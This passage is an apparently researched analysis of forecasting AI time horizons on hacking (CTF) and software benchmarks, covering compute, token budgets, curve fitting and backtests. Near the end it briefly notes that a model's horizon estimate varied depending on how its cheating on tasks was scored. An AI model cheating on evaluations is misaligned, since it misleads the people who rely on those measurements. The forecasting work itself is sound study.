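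A constant v therefore can't describe these results. The equation needs another term that makes extra tokens more useful as models improve. Without it, a forecaster would underestimate what next year's models can do with a large token budget.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* helps explain why the gain grows. It separates progress into the number of tasks a model can solve in at least two of five attempts, how consistently it solves them, and how many tokens it uses. On the CTFs, newer models improved on all three, and their token savings were larger than on any of the other five benchmarks analysed. Newer models can also solve harder tasks that need many tokens, which makes a large budget more valuable. This seems to outweigh the token savings, which by themselves would make a large budget less valuable because the model finishes sooner. However, the AI Security Institute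 found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

Longer tasks also need more tokens. Using 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, the AI Security Institute compared each task's human time with the fewest tokens that any tested model needed to solve it. The relation was

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^m

with m between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task twice as long therefore took 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. If running out of tokens were the only reason for failure, a budget 20 times larger would let a model solve tasks at least 20 times longer. The measured gain was sevenfold, so many failures near the horizon must have other causes.

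The institute roughly estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions. These figures rise faster than the fitted relation implies, and individual tasks vary widely. Mythos Preview, for instance, needed at most 2.5 million tokens for the longest tasks in AISI's suite.

The small budget remains in use because the strongest models succeed too often without it. In May, AISI wrote that it couldn't calculate time horizons at all without the 2.5-million-token cap. Neither trend is fully satisfactory for forecasting, because the capped trend understates what models can do and the trend at 50 million tokens relies on horizons that the tasks can't confirm.

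### Training compute

Measuring u is harder because it requires several models trained with different amounts of compute but the same methods. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in size. They plotted the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of training compute and fitted lines with a shared slope.

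The estimate of u was 0.454, so doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much compute. With 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude in compute, the shared slope explained 91% of the variation left after accounting for differences in level between models and benchmarks. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. This may be partly because Meta trained the larger Llama models on the same text as the smaller ones, although larger models normally benefit from more text. After adjusting for this, the slope explained 95%.

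The evidence is still thin. Most of the time horizons are converted from scores on other benchmarks, and the researchers measured Llama's directly but less carefully than METR usually does. Both model families date from 2024 and lack the reasoning training of later models.

The studies by Peters, Lyptus and AISI do not include an equivalent estimate for hacking. Researchers could get one by running a family of open-weight models on the public cyber benchmarks, though the smaller models might solve little beyond the terminal tasks. Until someone does, any value of u in a cyber forecast comes from software and general benchmarks.

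The equation assumes that the horizon grows as a power of compute, and theory gives a reason to expect this. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) considers a task with many steps in which one error causes failure. If a model fails at each step with a small probability ε, it can complete about 0.69/ε steps half the time. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon, and error rates tend to fall as a power of compute.

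This argument explains the shape of the growth better than its speed. By the same paper's estimate, halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute, which would make u only about 0.15. The measured value is three times higher, perhaps because models can notice and correct some of their errors, which the formula rules out.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Given u, a forecaster can estimate algorithmic progress as the growth that compute doesn't explain. At METR's older doubling time of seven months, the horizon doubled 1.71 times a year. Dividing by u, which is 0.454, gives about 3.8 yearly doublings in the product of compute and efficiency. Training compute accounts for roughly two of them and algorithms for the other 1.8, which corresponds to Whitfill and colleagues' estimate that algorithmic efficiency grew about 3.5-fold a year.

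Its 95% interval runs from about two-fold to 37-fold a year, so the data are compatible with both slow and extremely fast algorithmic progress. The point estimate is close to those from other methods. Fogelson and colleagues use 2.8-fold a year, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. For training compute, they use growth of 4.1-fold a year, which they split into a threefold rise in spending and a 1.36-fold rise in computing power per dollar. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate was four- to fivefold a year. These rates predate reasoning models and describe language models in general, so they may not apply to current progress in hacking.

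Applying the same subtraction to the cyber trends shows how much they leave unexplained. Suppose that u is 0.454 for hacking too and that training compute still grows 4.1-fold a year:

| Trend | Yearly doublings of the horizon | Growth left for everything except training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus since 2024 (5.7 months) | 2.1 | 6-fold a year |
| AISI at 2.5 million tokens (4.7 months) | 2.6 | 12-fold a year |
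| AISI at 50 million tokens (about 2.9 months) | 4.1 | about 125-fold a year |

The last two rows describe many of the same models, and the developers made the same improvements whichever token budget AISI later chose. The remainder changes tenfold with the test settings, so it can't measure algorithmic efficiency alone. It also includes better data, new kinds of training and the growing benefit from tokens.

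Even the smaller remainders are well above the general estimates of 2.8 and 3.5. This may be because hacking responds more strongly to compute than the Llama and Qwen results suggest. With efficiency growing 3.5-fold a year, a u of 0.66 would be enough to explain AISI's 4.7 months. Alternatively, methods may have improved unusually fast since late 2024, or developers may have trained their models on more coding and hacking tasks. The trend data fit all of these explanations, but each gives a different forecast if spending on compute slows.

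### Training data

Training compute, C, already partly accounts for the amount of data, because training on twice as much text takes about twice as many operations. The separate data term, Q, therefore has to represent how useful the data are for hacking. A thousand worked solutions to CTFs could improve a model's hacking more than a much larger amount of ordinary web text, while adding almost nothing to C.

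The most direct experiment is to take one model, train a copy of it on hacking tasks and compare the two. CTFs suit this because developers can generate and grade attempts automatically. CTF-Dojo, for example, trains models in CTF environments. To estimate x, researchers would need to repeat the training with different amounts of data and test every copy on tasks with known human completion times. None of the horizon studies of hacking does this, so they provide no estimate of x for the equation.

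Benchmark gains from such training can still give a rough idea of its effect. If training raised a model's success rate from 20% to 30% on tasks of similar length, the gain would be 0.9 doublings on a success curve with a slope of 0.6, or about five months at the Lyptus rate. But practice on CTFs may improve a model's results on other CTFs much more than its ability to attack a company. A fair test would include a different kind of task, such as finding vulnerabilities in real programs, and exclude any task whose solution might be in the training set.

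The missing estimate makes sudden changes hard to forecast. Compute grows in large, expensive steps that outsiders can partly track through spending and data centres. A developer could add a large set of hacking tasks to its training much faster than it could add compute, and without announcing it. The next model would then appear well above the trend, and its release date and training compute would not explain why.

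### What a slowdown would do to the forecast

If an input produced a share s of past growth and then stops growing, the doubling time changes from d to

d / (1 − s)

An input responsible for a third of the growth would lengthen a doubling time of 5.7 months to 8.6. The difficulty is in finding s, because no study has estimated it for hacking. The growth rates that Fogelson and colleagues use for language models in general allow an illustration. It starts from Lyptus's horizon of 3.2 hours, assumes that the slowdown begins at once, and attributes all past growth to compute and algorithms:

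| Change | Doubling time | Wait for a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.7 months | 21 months |
| Computing power per dollar stops improving | 6.5 months | 24 months |
| Algorithms stop improving | 9.9 months | 36 months |
| Spending stops growing, algorithms improve as before | 10.4 months | 38 months |
| Spending stops growing, algorithms slow in proportion to compute | 26 months | 95 months |

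The last two rows start from the same freeze in spending but differ by almost five years. Researchers need compute to test new ideas, so slower compute growth may also slow algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for experiments is the main limit on this progress. In their model, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

They also tried a version in which research staff contribute to progress and grow in number 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then lowered the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. A bigger objection is that AI systems might do much of the research themselves and find improvements without a matching increase in compute. The researchers acknowledge that their model assumes this won't happen, so its projected delays would be too long if AI research sped up in that way.

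The delay caused by a slowdown depends on its timing as well as its size. If the horizon keeps doubling every 5.7 months for a year and the rate then halves, a 40-hour horizon arrives nine months late and a working-month horizon about 20 months late. Timing also explains the long delays in Whitfill and colleagues' main scenario, which uses OpenAI's projections of its spending. In that scenario, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. The 50% horizon for software tasks reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80% horizon, which starts out shorter, reaches it seven years late.

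If the returns to compute are also diminishing, as the bend in the data weakly suggests, even a one-week horizon would come seven years late instead of two. Part of this forecast is already out of date. METR's November 2026 update put the horizon of the best software models at about a working week, so a slowdown in 2028 can't delay that milestone. The proportional rule could still hold from the new starting point, but a forecaster would need to refit it to the faster recent trend.

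Slower growth in token budgets wouldn't affect AISI's main trend, which holds the budget fixed, but it would affect a forecast of what attackers can do. With a v of 0.65, doubling the budget every year would shorten a 4.7-month doubling time to about 3.7 months, and the doubling time would return to 4.7 months if budgets stopped growing. As AISI points out, falling prices put larger budgets within reach of more people, so an attacker's token budget can keep growing even if their spending doesn't.

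A fixed token cap could also create an apparent slowdown. Once most of a model's failures come from running out of tokens, it must use tokens about 1.6 to 2 times as efficiently to double its horizon. If efficiency improved more slowly than that, the capped trend would flatten even while models with larger budgets kept improving. Testers can distinguish this from a real slowdown by checking whether success rates are still rising at the cap.

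Some developers may slow down while others don't. Fogelson and colleagues compare a frontier developer whose spending keeps rising with a second developer whose spending stays constant but who still benefits from better hardware and shared algorithms. At the growth rates they assume, the second developer advances at 55% of the frontier's pace. If both start with a 3.2-hour horizon and the frontier developer's horizon doubles every 5.7 months, it will be about seven times longer than the second developer's after three years and about 50 times longer after six.

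On any fixed task, however, the second developer eventually catches up. With a slope of 0.6, the frontier model succeeds at a four-hour task 97% of the time after three years, and the other model 87%. After six years both succeed more than 98% of the time. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap on any measure with an upper limit eventually shrinks to zero, even if the gap in compute grows exponentially. The gap can keep growing on a measure without a limit, such as the time horizon. For a defender worried about one particular attack, slower spending by some developers mostly delays the threat. It makes a lasting difference only if the danger comes from the longest attack anyone can carry out.

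## How the choice of curve changes the forecast

Even if every input keeps growing as before, a forecaster still has to choose a functional form, the type of curve that the trend will follow. Several forms fit the existing results about equally well, but their forecast dates differ by months or years.

### Four candidate curves

In the formulas below, H is the time horizon t months after a starting date, H0 is the horizon on that date, and d is the doubling time at that point. The simplest candidate is a single exponential:

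H = H0 × 2^(t/d)

It assumes that progress multiplies the horizon by the same factor every month, however long the horizon already is.

An exponential with a break has one doubling time, d1, up to month B and another, d2, after it:

H = H0 × 2^(B/d1) × 2^((t − B)/d2) for t > B

An exponential with a break assumes that something specific changed the pace of growth, such as the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. AISI's doubling time of eight months is an average since early 2023 and roughly matches a single exponential. Its doubling time of 4.7 months is the pace after a break in late 2024 and roughly matches an exponential with a break. The formula can't be used to predict when the next break will come.

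A trend can also speed up continuously. If each doubling takes a fraction r less time than the one before, the first n doublings take

d × (1 − (1 − r)^n) / r months

This total never exceeds d/r, however large n gets, so the horizon becomes infinite at a fixed date. If the first doubling takes 4.7 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, that date is 47 months away. An infinite horizon means that the model succeeds at the stated rate on tasks of any length, which a system as capable as human experts might do without having unlimited ability.

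AI systems may speed up their own development, which is one reason to expect shorter doubling times. The scenario AI 2027 argued that METR's trend follows a curve with shortening doubling times, but *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* concludes that METR's measurements don't yet support the claim well. On some accelerating curves, the doubling time keeps shrinking but the horizon is still finite at every date. This happens, for example, if the logarithm of the horizon grows with the square of time.

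The last candidate is a logistic curve, also called a sigmoid, which starts like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling, L:

H = L / (1 + 2^(−(t − t0)/d))

Here d is the early doubling time and t0 is the month when the horizon reaches half its ceiling. After this inflection point, the horizon gains fewer hours each month. Using this curve means assuming that progress depends on something that will run out, such as affordable compute or useful training data.

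### From 16 minutes to a working day

AISI estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The table shows how many months after that release each curve reaches three longer horizons. The 16-hour ceiling and the return to a slower pace are illustrations, not estimates.

| Curve | 8 hours | 40 hours | 167 hours (a working month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 8 months | 39 | 58 | 74 |
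| Exponential, doubling every 4.7 months | 23 | 34 | 44 |
| 4.7 months for the first year, then 8 months | 31 | 49 | 66 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter, starting from 4.7 months | 19 | 25 | 29 |
| Logistic with a 16-hour ceiling, starting from 4.7 months | 28 | never | never |

Depending on the curve, the eight-hour date ranges from April 2027 to December 2028, a spread of 20 months. When AISI fitted an exponential and left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which puts the eight-hour date 20 to 25 months after September 2025. The range of dates across curves is therefore more than four times as wide as the range from leaving out a model.

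The dates the curves predict also move further apart as the target gets longer. The 4.7-month exponential and the curve with a shrinking doubling time reach eight hours four months apart, but they reach a working month 14 months apart. Someone planning for 2029 therefore has to decide whether growth is accelerating, while a forecaster who needs an answer for the next year can often leave that open.

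The date when an accelerating curve becomes infinite is especially uncertain. If each doubling is 5% shorter than the last, the horizon reaches eight hours after 21 months and becomes infinite in July 2033. If each is 20% shorter, it reaches eight hours five months sooner, after 16 months, but becomes infinite almost six years sooner, around September 2027.

### From 27% to 95%

The choice of curve also matters when scores are percentages. Peters reports that the score on OpenAI's internal CTF benchmark rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, a gain of 49 percentage points in 104 days. A straight line through the two scores reaches 95% after another 40 days, on 29 December, and 100% in early January. After that, it gives impossible scores above 100%.

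Log-odds avoid this problem because they have no upper or lower limit. For a success rate p, they are ln(p/(1 − p)). The two scores have log-odds of −0.99 and 1.15, and 95% corresponds to 2.94. If the log-odds keep rising at the same daily rate, the score reaches 95% after 87 more days, on 14 February 2026, and 99% in early May.

| Target | Straight line | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 29 December 2025 | 14 February 2026 |
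| 99% | 7 January 2026 | 5 May 2026 |

Between August and November, the two curves never differ by more than 1.2 percentage points, so scores from more models released in those months would hardly have helped to choose between them. Scores from older models would have helped, because the straight line implies a score of zero in June 2025, while the log-odds curve gives about 10%.

The log-odds curve is the better default because it stays between 0% and 100% and agrees with the time-horizon method. In that method, whenever the horizon grows exponentially, the log-odds of success on tasks of a given length rise in a straight line. But the log-odds curve assumes that models can eventually solve every task. If 6% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach a score of 95%.

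Two points also provide very little evidence about the usual pace. On a success curve with a slope of 0.6, this rise equals about 3.6 doublings of the horizon in three and a half months, which is far faster than any trend fitted to more models. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a specialised coding model and GPT-5 is a general one, so part of the rise may be a one-off gain from specialisation.

### The case for a sigmoid

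The longest argument about the shape of the curve concerns METR's software data, because that series covers the most years. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and placed its inflection on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out. METR's original study had also considered a sigmoid, but placed the inflection far in the future.

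Ge and colleagues' sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This gap doesn't settle which curve fits better, because METR minimised a different error. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which measures errors relative to the true value, while Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, which measures errors in minutes.

If a curve predicts three minutes for a model whose horizon is two seconds, and 150 minutes for a model whose horizon is 160 minutes, the second error is more than three times as large as the first when measured in minutes. On a logarithmic scale, the first error is 6.5 doublings and the second is less than a tenth of a doubling. A fit that measures error in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, and a curve that METR fitted to the whole history will naturally score worse by that measure.

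Ge and colleagues also proposed an explanation for why growth might level off. They treat a model's horizon as the product of its base ability and a gain from reasoning training:

H = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow a sigmoid in the release date, and the constants γ1 and γ2 set how much each contributes. The reasoning term adds nothing for models without reasoning training. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

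On this view, the long exponential came from a series of technologies that each grew quickly and then slowed. Extending it means assuming that another breakthrough as large as reasoning will arrive in time. Even if the dates are wrong, this view is useful because it identifies what would have to happen for growth to continue.

The idea behind the two-part model is stronger than the evidence for it. The model's error was 204, compared with 2,875 for a version that replaced both sigmoids with exponentials. But that version includes METR's single exponential, which had an error of 340, as a special case when the reasoning term is close to zero, so it should be able to do at least as well. It did worse because the researchers fitted it to success and failure on individual tasks and then scored it on the horizons. Its error therefore reflects the fitting method as well as the shape of the curve.

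They also prove that a product of sigmoids with evenly spaced inflections grows exponentially at first and eventually levels off. In that simplified version, the doubling time lengthens each time a sigmoid passes its inflection, but METR's doubling time has shortened. The model they fitted can reproduce a speed-up only because the reasoning term switches on partway through.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, including that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it and that their models have more parameters than METR's. They also call continued exponential growth plausible. A version for the ICML machine-learning conference, *Position*, replaces the question in the title with the claim that capabilities are not increasing exponentially. The abstract still says the aim is to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and the paper does this more convincingly than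 it shows that growth is slowing.

The best-known reply is Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published in May 2026. It accepts that every exponential eventually levels off but objects to assuming that this happens at the time of the analysis. Official forecasts of solar power repeatedly predicted that growth was about to flatten, but it continued each year. The essay also points out that the next model released after Ge and colleagues' analysis was well above their curve.

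That result counts against their single sigmoid and its date, but a sigmoid with a higher ceiling could also pass through the new point.

### The case that the data can't decide

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* uses METR's newer data, which run to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and reaches a different conclusion. It estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together, and tries four curves for ability over time. One is a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. The power law can bend either way but bent upwards when fitted, the quadratic accelerates, and the saturating curve levels off.

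All four fit about equally well. They had nearly identical errors when predicting success, and their scores on left-out results differed by at most about six points. The forecasts for the 50% horizon were much further apart:

| Path of ability | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
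| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

Some forecasters associate the 125-year horizon with fully automated coding. The linear and quadratic curves reach that horizon 31 months apart, and neither curve's average date falls inside the other's interval.

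The analysis also tried a curve in which the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimated date barely moved from the prior, the range of dates assumed before looking at the data, so the results contained almost no information about when, or whether, this would happen.

In the comments, a METR researcher replied that METR has data back to 2019 and that some of these curves wouldn't fit the earlier models well. He expected a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law to fit the whole period best. After a refit with the older data, the curves still scored nearly equally, but the data now showed a kink that no single smooth curve followed well. The comparison left out the obvious candidate, a line with a break.

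A second disagreement concerned the 80% horizon, the measure AISI uses for its recent cyber trend. It can be defined as the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length, or as the length at which it completes 80% of randomly chosen tasks of that length. The first gives a much longer horizon, because tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. In the reanalysis, the best model's horizon was about 110 minutes by the first definition and five or six minutes by the second. METR reported 42 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

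The post says METR uses roughly the first definition, but METR's researchers replied that their method is closer to the second. In the comments, the post's author conceded that the description was wrong but doubted that METR's method clearly matches either definition. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice METR's figures, so the much lower estimate is doubtful. Changing the definition shifts every horizon by a similar factor and doesn't change the doubling time. On the linear curve, switching from the first definition to the second delays the date when the horizon reaches one month from February 2029 to October 2030. Under the second definition, switching from the linear to the quadratic curve brings that date forward to January 2029, so the two choices matter about equally.

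### METR's own test of its assumptions

Besides the growth curve, the method uses a curve in its first stage to describe how success falls as tasks get longer. METR tested eleven alternatives to this first-stage curve in March 2026. Some allowed occasional failures on very easy tasks, and others followed the success rates without assuming a formula. For Claude Opus 4.6, then the strongest model, reasonable choices changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about two. The horizons of most other models changed less.

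Noise in the task times also affected the newest models most. METR estimated its effect by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. Correcting for noise this way lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to seven hours and 38 minutes, but had no substantial effect on models before Opus 4.5. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to seven hours and 11 minutes. METR considers the noise estimate very uncertain and thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of these modelling decisions.

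These corrections move a forecast date by only a few months. A factor of 1.5 is 0.58 doublings, or a little over two months at a four-month doubling time. They distort the curve's apparent shape more seriously because they fall mostly on the last points. If the horizon doubled every four months for a year but the method overstated the final model's horizon by 0.65 doublings, as the noise estimate suggests for Opus 4.6, the horizon would appear to have doubled every 3.3 months, which a forecaster could mistake for acceleration.

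The time scale can also change a trend's shape. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute METR's exponential, but they find that difficulty barely rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. The frontier's time horizon passed through that range in 2023 and 2024, so it could have grown quickly while models' ability improved slowly. If so, ability has accelerated more sharply since late 2024 than the time horizon has.

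### Why the ceiling stays hidden

A logistic curve and an exponential with the same early growth are almost identical while the horizon is far below the ceiling. Dividing one formula by the other gives

logistic horizon = (1 − H/L) × exponential horizon

A model at 1% of the ceiling is therefore only 1% below the exponential. The table shows how the gap grows, and how soon the inflection follows if the early doubling time is 4.7 months:

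| Horizon as a share of the ceiling | Shortfall from the exponential | Months until the inflection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 31 |
| 10% | 10% | 15 |
| 25% | 25% | 7 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

METR advises against drawing conclusions from differences of 10% or 20% between models. A forecaster therefore couldn't detect the shortfall at 10% of the ceiling, even though growth would start to level off 15 months later. At 25%, the shortfall might be just detectable across several models.

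Nobody can estimate the ceiling from the data until the shortfall is visible. Doubling the ceiling, L, and moving the inflection one doubling time later gives practically the same early curve, so any large ceiling fits. Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon is 1.7% of the illustrative 16-hour ceiling. In September 2025, a curve that never reaches a 40-hour horizon was therefore within 2% of one that reaches it in 34 months, too close for more precise measurements to have helped much.

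Fits to the same data can put the inflection in the past or far in the future because, when the curve has barely bent, the result depends on a little noise in the last two or three AI models. The best-fitting ceiling is low and close if those models happen to fall slightly below the trend, and infinite if they fall slightly above it.

Accelerating curves are also hard to distinguish from a plain exponential at first, though for less time. If the first doubling takes 4.7 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon after one year is only 18% longer than on the plain exponential. After two years it is about three times as long.

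The limits of the tests also make the trend harder to interpret. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite introduced in its January update take eight hours or more. Near that limit, the fitting method can sharply raise the estimated horizons or hold them down. A bend in the curve that appears just as models run out of hard tasks is therefore poor evidence that their progress has sped up or slowed down.

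### What model comparison can do with ten points

A curve with more parameters always fits past data at least as well, so we can't choose between curves by the size of the remaining error alone. Standard criteria add a penalty for each parameter. With ten models, a curve with one extra parameter scores better on the Bayesian information criterion only if it reduces the total squared error by at least 21%. The threshold is 18% for the Akaike criterion, or 45% with its correction for small samples. A modest bend in the curve can therefore be enough to justify the extra parameter under the first two criteria but not under the corrected one.

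Even a consistent selection rule such as the BIC has little power to detect a bend in so few data points. Suppose ten models appear at regular intervals over 18 months, and each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last, starting from 4.7 months. A straight line on the logarithmic scale would miss the true horizons by only about 7% on average. If individual models also scatter around the trend by about a quarter, the BIC would choose a curve over the line roughly 40% of the time, compared with about 20% if the trend were straight. A forecaster who sees the BIC choose the curve should therefore only about double their odds in favour of a bend.

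Testing curves on later data is better, because forecasters also have to predict results they haven't seen. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to early models, used them to predict later ones, and repeated the test after adding each new model. The main score was the prediction error over the next six months. Epoch AI ran the test on METR's time horizons, its own capabilities index, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index of unusual machine-learning tasks.

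Separate straight lines for reasoning and other models performed best on the first three metrics, with progress two to three times faster among the reasoning models. The machine-learning index showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that the first three measure skills that developers can easily train, because software can check the answers. Software can also check the answers to hacking tasks with a flag, so a break in the trend in late 2024 is plausible for them too.

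Epoch AI also removed observations to check how stable the ranking was. Several accelerating curves remained close to the best on each measure, so it concluded that it "cannot pin down a precise growth rate". The test is good evidence that a single straight line since 2023 is wrong for METR's series. It provides no evidence about a ceiling, because none of the eight curves levels off. A curve that performs best over six months may also predict the next three years poorly.

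Predicting the left-out results in the four-path comparison is an even easier test. The same model's results on other tasks still show how capable it was, so predicting the missing result depends very little on the growth curve. Similar scores on this test therefore don't mean that the curves will forecast equally well. Testing their forecasts requires leaving out every result from the newest models.

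### Averaging curves and choosing priors

When no curve fits the data clearly better than the others, a forecaster can keep several and give each a weight. The weight combines a prior, meaning how plausible the curve seemed beforehand, with how well the curve fits. If the fits are nearly equal, the final weights stay close to the priors.

Two forecasters could use AISI's starting point and still reach different forecasts by weighting the curves differently. Suppose the first gives 30% to the eight-month exponential, 40% to the 4.7-month one, 15% to shrinking doublings and 15% to a ceiling below eight hours. Ignoring the uncertainty within each curve, only the 4.7-month exponential and shrinking doublings reach an eight-hour horizon by the end of 2027, so the first forecaster gives that outcome a 55% chance. The second gives the same four curves 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%, and gets 80%. The data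 would barely favour either forecaster, but publishing the weights lets others see where the two disagree.

To combine several curves, a forecaster does better to average the probability of reaching the target by a given date than to average dates or horizons. An average date doesn't exist if one curve never reaches the target. An average horizon is dominated by any curve whose horizon becomes infinite on a specific date. If one curve becomes infinite in August 2029, for example, giving it even 1% of the weight makes the average horizon on that date infinite.

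For forecasters who want a prior that doesn't depend on a theory of AI, Astral Codex Ten suggests Lindy's law. This rule of thumb says that a process will last about as long again as it already has, if nothing else is known about it. In Astral Codex Ten's version, a trend that has lasted *a* years has a probability of *a*/(*a* + *s*) of lasting another *s* years. Counting from 2019, the AI trend is seven years old, so the formula gives a 22% chance that it ends within two years.

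The chance of a break depends heavily on which trend one counts. AISI's 4.7-month trend began in late 2024 and was about 17 months old when AISI estimated it. Lindy's law gives it a 59% chance of ending within two years. The law doesn't predict the direction of the change, so the next break could make growth faster.

The causes of progress are a better basis for a prior than the age of the trend. If developers have already paid for the data centres they will use next year, a compute limit is unlikely to flatten the curve before then. If AI systems are doing a growing share of AI research, a forecast in which doubling times keep shrinking deserves more weight. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that anyone who expects a sigmoid should either model these causes or explain why the trend should end so much sooner than its age suggests. Anyone who forecasts an end date should meet the same standard,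 because the horizons contain no more information about that date than about a ceiling.

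## Forecasts compared with later results

By December 2026, enough new models had come out to check most of the published trend lines. AISI's two lines were roughly one to two doublings too low for spring and summer 2026. Peters's line seems to have had about the right slope, but its starting horizon was roughly a tenth of the value given by Lyptus's later trend. Lyptus's line has not yet had a proper test.

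### How to score a trend line

Misses are easiest to compare in doublings:

error = log₂(observed horizon / forecast horizon)

A positive error means the model did better than the line. If the line gives one hour and the model reaches three, the error is 1.58 doublings. Multiplying by the line's doubling time converts this to months, so the model is 7.4 months ahead of a line that doubles every 4.7 months, or 12.7 months ahead of one that doubles every eight.

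A forecast should also come with an interval, and a 95% interval should contain the outcome 95% of the time. The intervals in most horizon studies can't do this job, because they describe the uncertainty in the doubling time or in one model's horizon. A new model can land well away from a line even if the line is right. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the forecast error, S, follows from

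S² = (t × e)² + s² + m²

Here t is the number of months ahead, e is the standard error of the growth rate in doublings per month, s is the usual scatter of models around the trend, and m is the error in measuring the new model. For AISI's 4.7-month line, the rough interval of three to six months calculated earlier corresponds to an e of about 0.04. If s and m are each half a doubling, the 95% interval six months ahead extends a factor of 2.8 above and below the line, compared with 1.4 from the error in the growth rate alone. Two years ahead, the full interval extends a factor of five each way.

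A single later result is a weak test of a fitted line, so forecasters also use backtests. In a one-step-ahead backtest, they fit the line to the first few models, predict the next model's result from its release date and record the error. They then add that model, refit the line and predict the one after. The average signed error shows whether the method tends to predict too low or too high, and the average size of the errors, ignoring sign, shows how accurate it is. If there are ten models and the first fit uses five, the backtest gives only five errors.

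A simpler version uses one cutoff date. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software business, fits a line to METR's horizons for frontier models released before coding agents took off, then compares the line with later models. For its forecasts, it resamples the models 10,000 times and reports the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which doesn't include the error from METR's choice of tasks.

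The study also omits every model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours, because METR considers such estimates unreliable. This is sensible when fitting a line, but in a backtest it would remove the models that exceeded the old line by the most, making the line look more accurate than it was. It would be fairer to record such a model as "at least 16 hours", which still gives a minimum for the error.

Revised data cause a similar problem. When METR moved to a larger task suite, its estimates for old and new models changed by different amounts, so a backtest on the revised figures tests a trend line that forecasters could not have fitted with the data they had at the time.

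Sometimes later results don't settle whether a forecast was too high or too low. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours in February 2026, so a doubling time of four months gives a forecast of 24 hours for June. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol that month ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. The forecast was 1.1 doublings too high by the lowest estimate and at least 3.5 doublings too low by the highest.

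### AISI's lines and the models of April 2026

AISI published its estimate of an eight-month doubling time in December 2025, four months before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out. In February it produced an internal estimate of 4.7 months, but it did not publish that figure until May, when both models had exceeded the trend it implied. Before April, forecasters outside AISI had only the eight-month estimate, which AISI had described as an upper bound on the doubling time.

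To score the lines, we can start both from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon of 16 minutes in late September 2025. Mythos Preview followed a little over six months later, on 7 April. By then the 4.7-month line reaches about 40 minutes and the eight-month line about 28. (AISI's fitted lines may pass somewhat above or below Sonnet 4.5, which would shift both figures.)

Mythos Preview's result is harder to measure precisely because it solved all of AISI's longest tasks. But the lines also imply a chance of solving those tasks, which we can compare with what happened. If all six take ten hours and the success curve has a slope of 0.6, a model on the 4.7-month line would have had a 28% chance of solving each. If its successes were independent, its chance of solving all six would have been about one in 2,000. Starting the line twice as high raises this only to about one in 200.

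The tasks are probably not independent, since a model that can do one is more likely to be able to do the rest. The true chance is therefore between one in 2,000 and 28%. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six tasks every time under the same token limit, which makes luck an even less likely explanation.

AISI later gave a horizon that allows a direct score. In July 2026 it put the frontier's 80% horizon at roughly two hours with the usual 2.5 million tokens. The size of the miss depends on whether that estimate belongs to a model from April or to a newer one:

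| | 4.7-month line | 8-month line |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for April 2026 | 40 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Miss if the two-hour model dates from April | 1.6 doublings (7 months) | 2.1 doublings (17 months) |
| Forecast for July 2026 | 65 minutes | 36 minutes |
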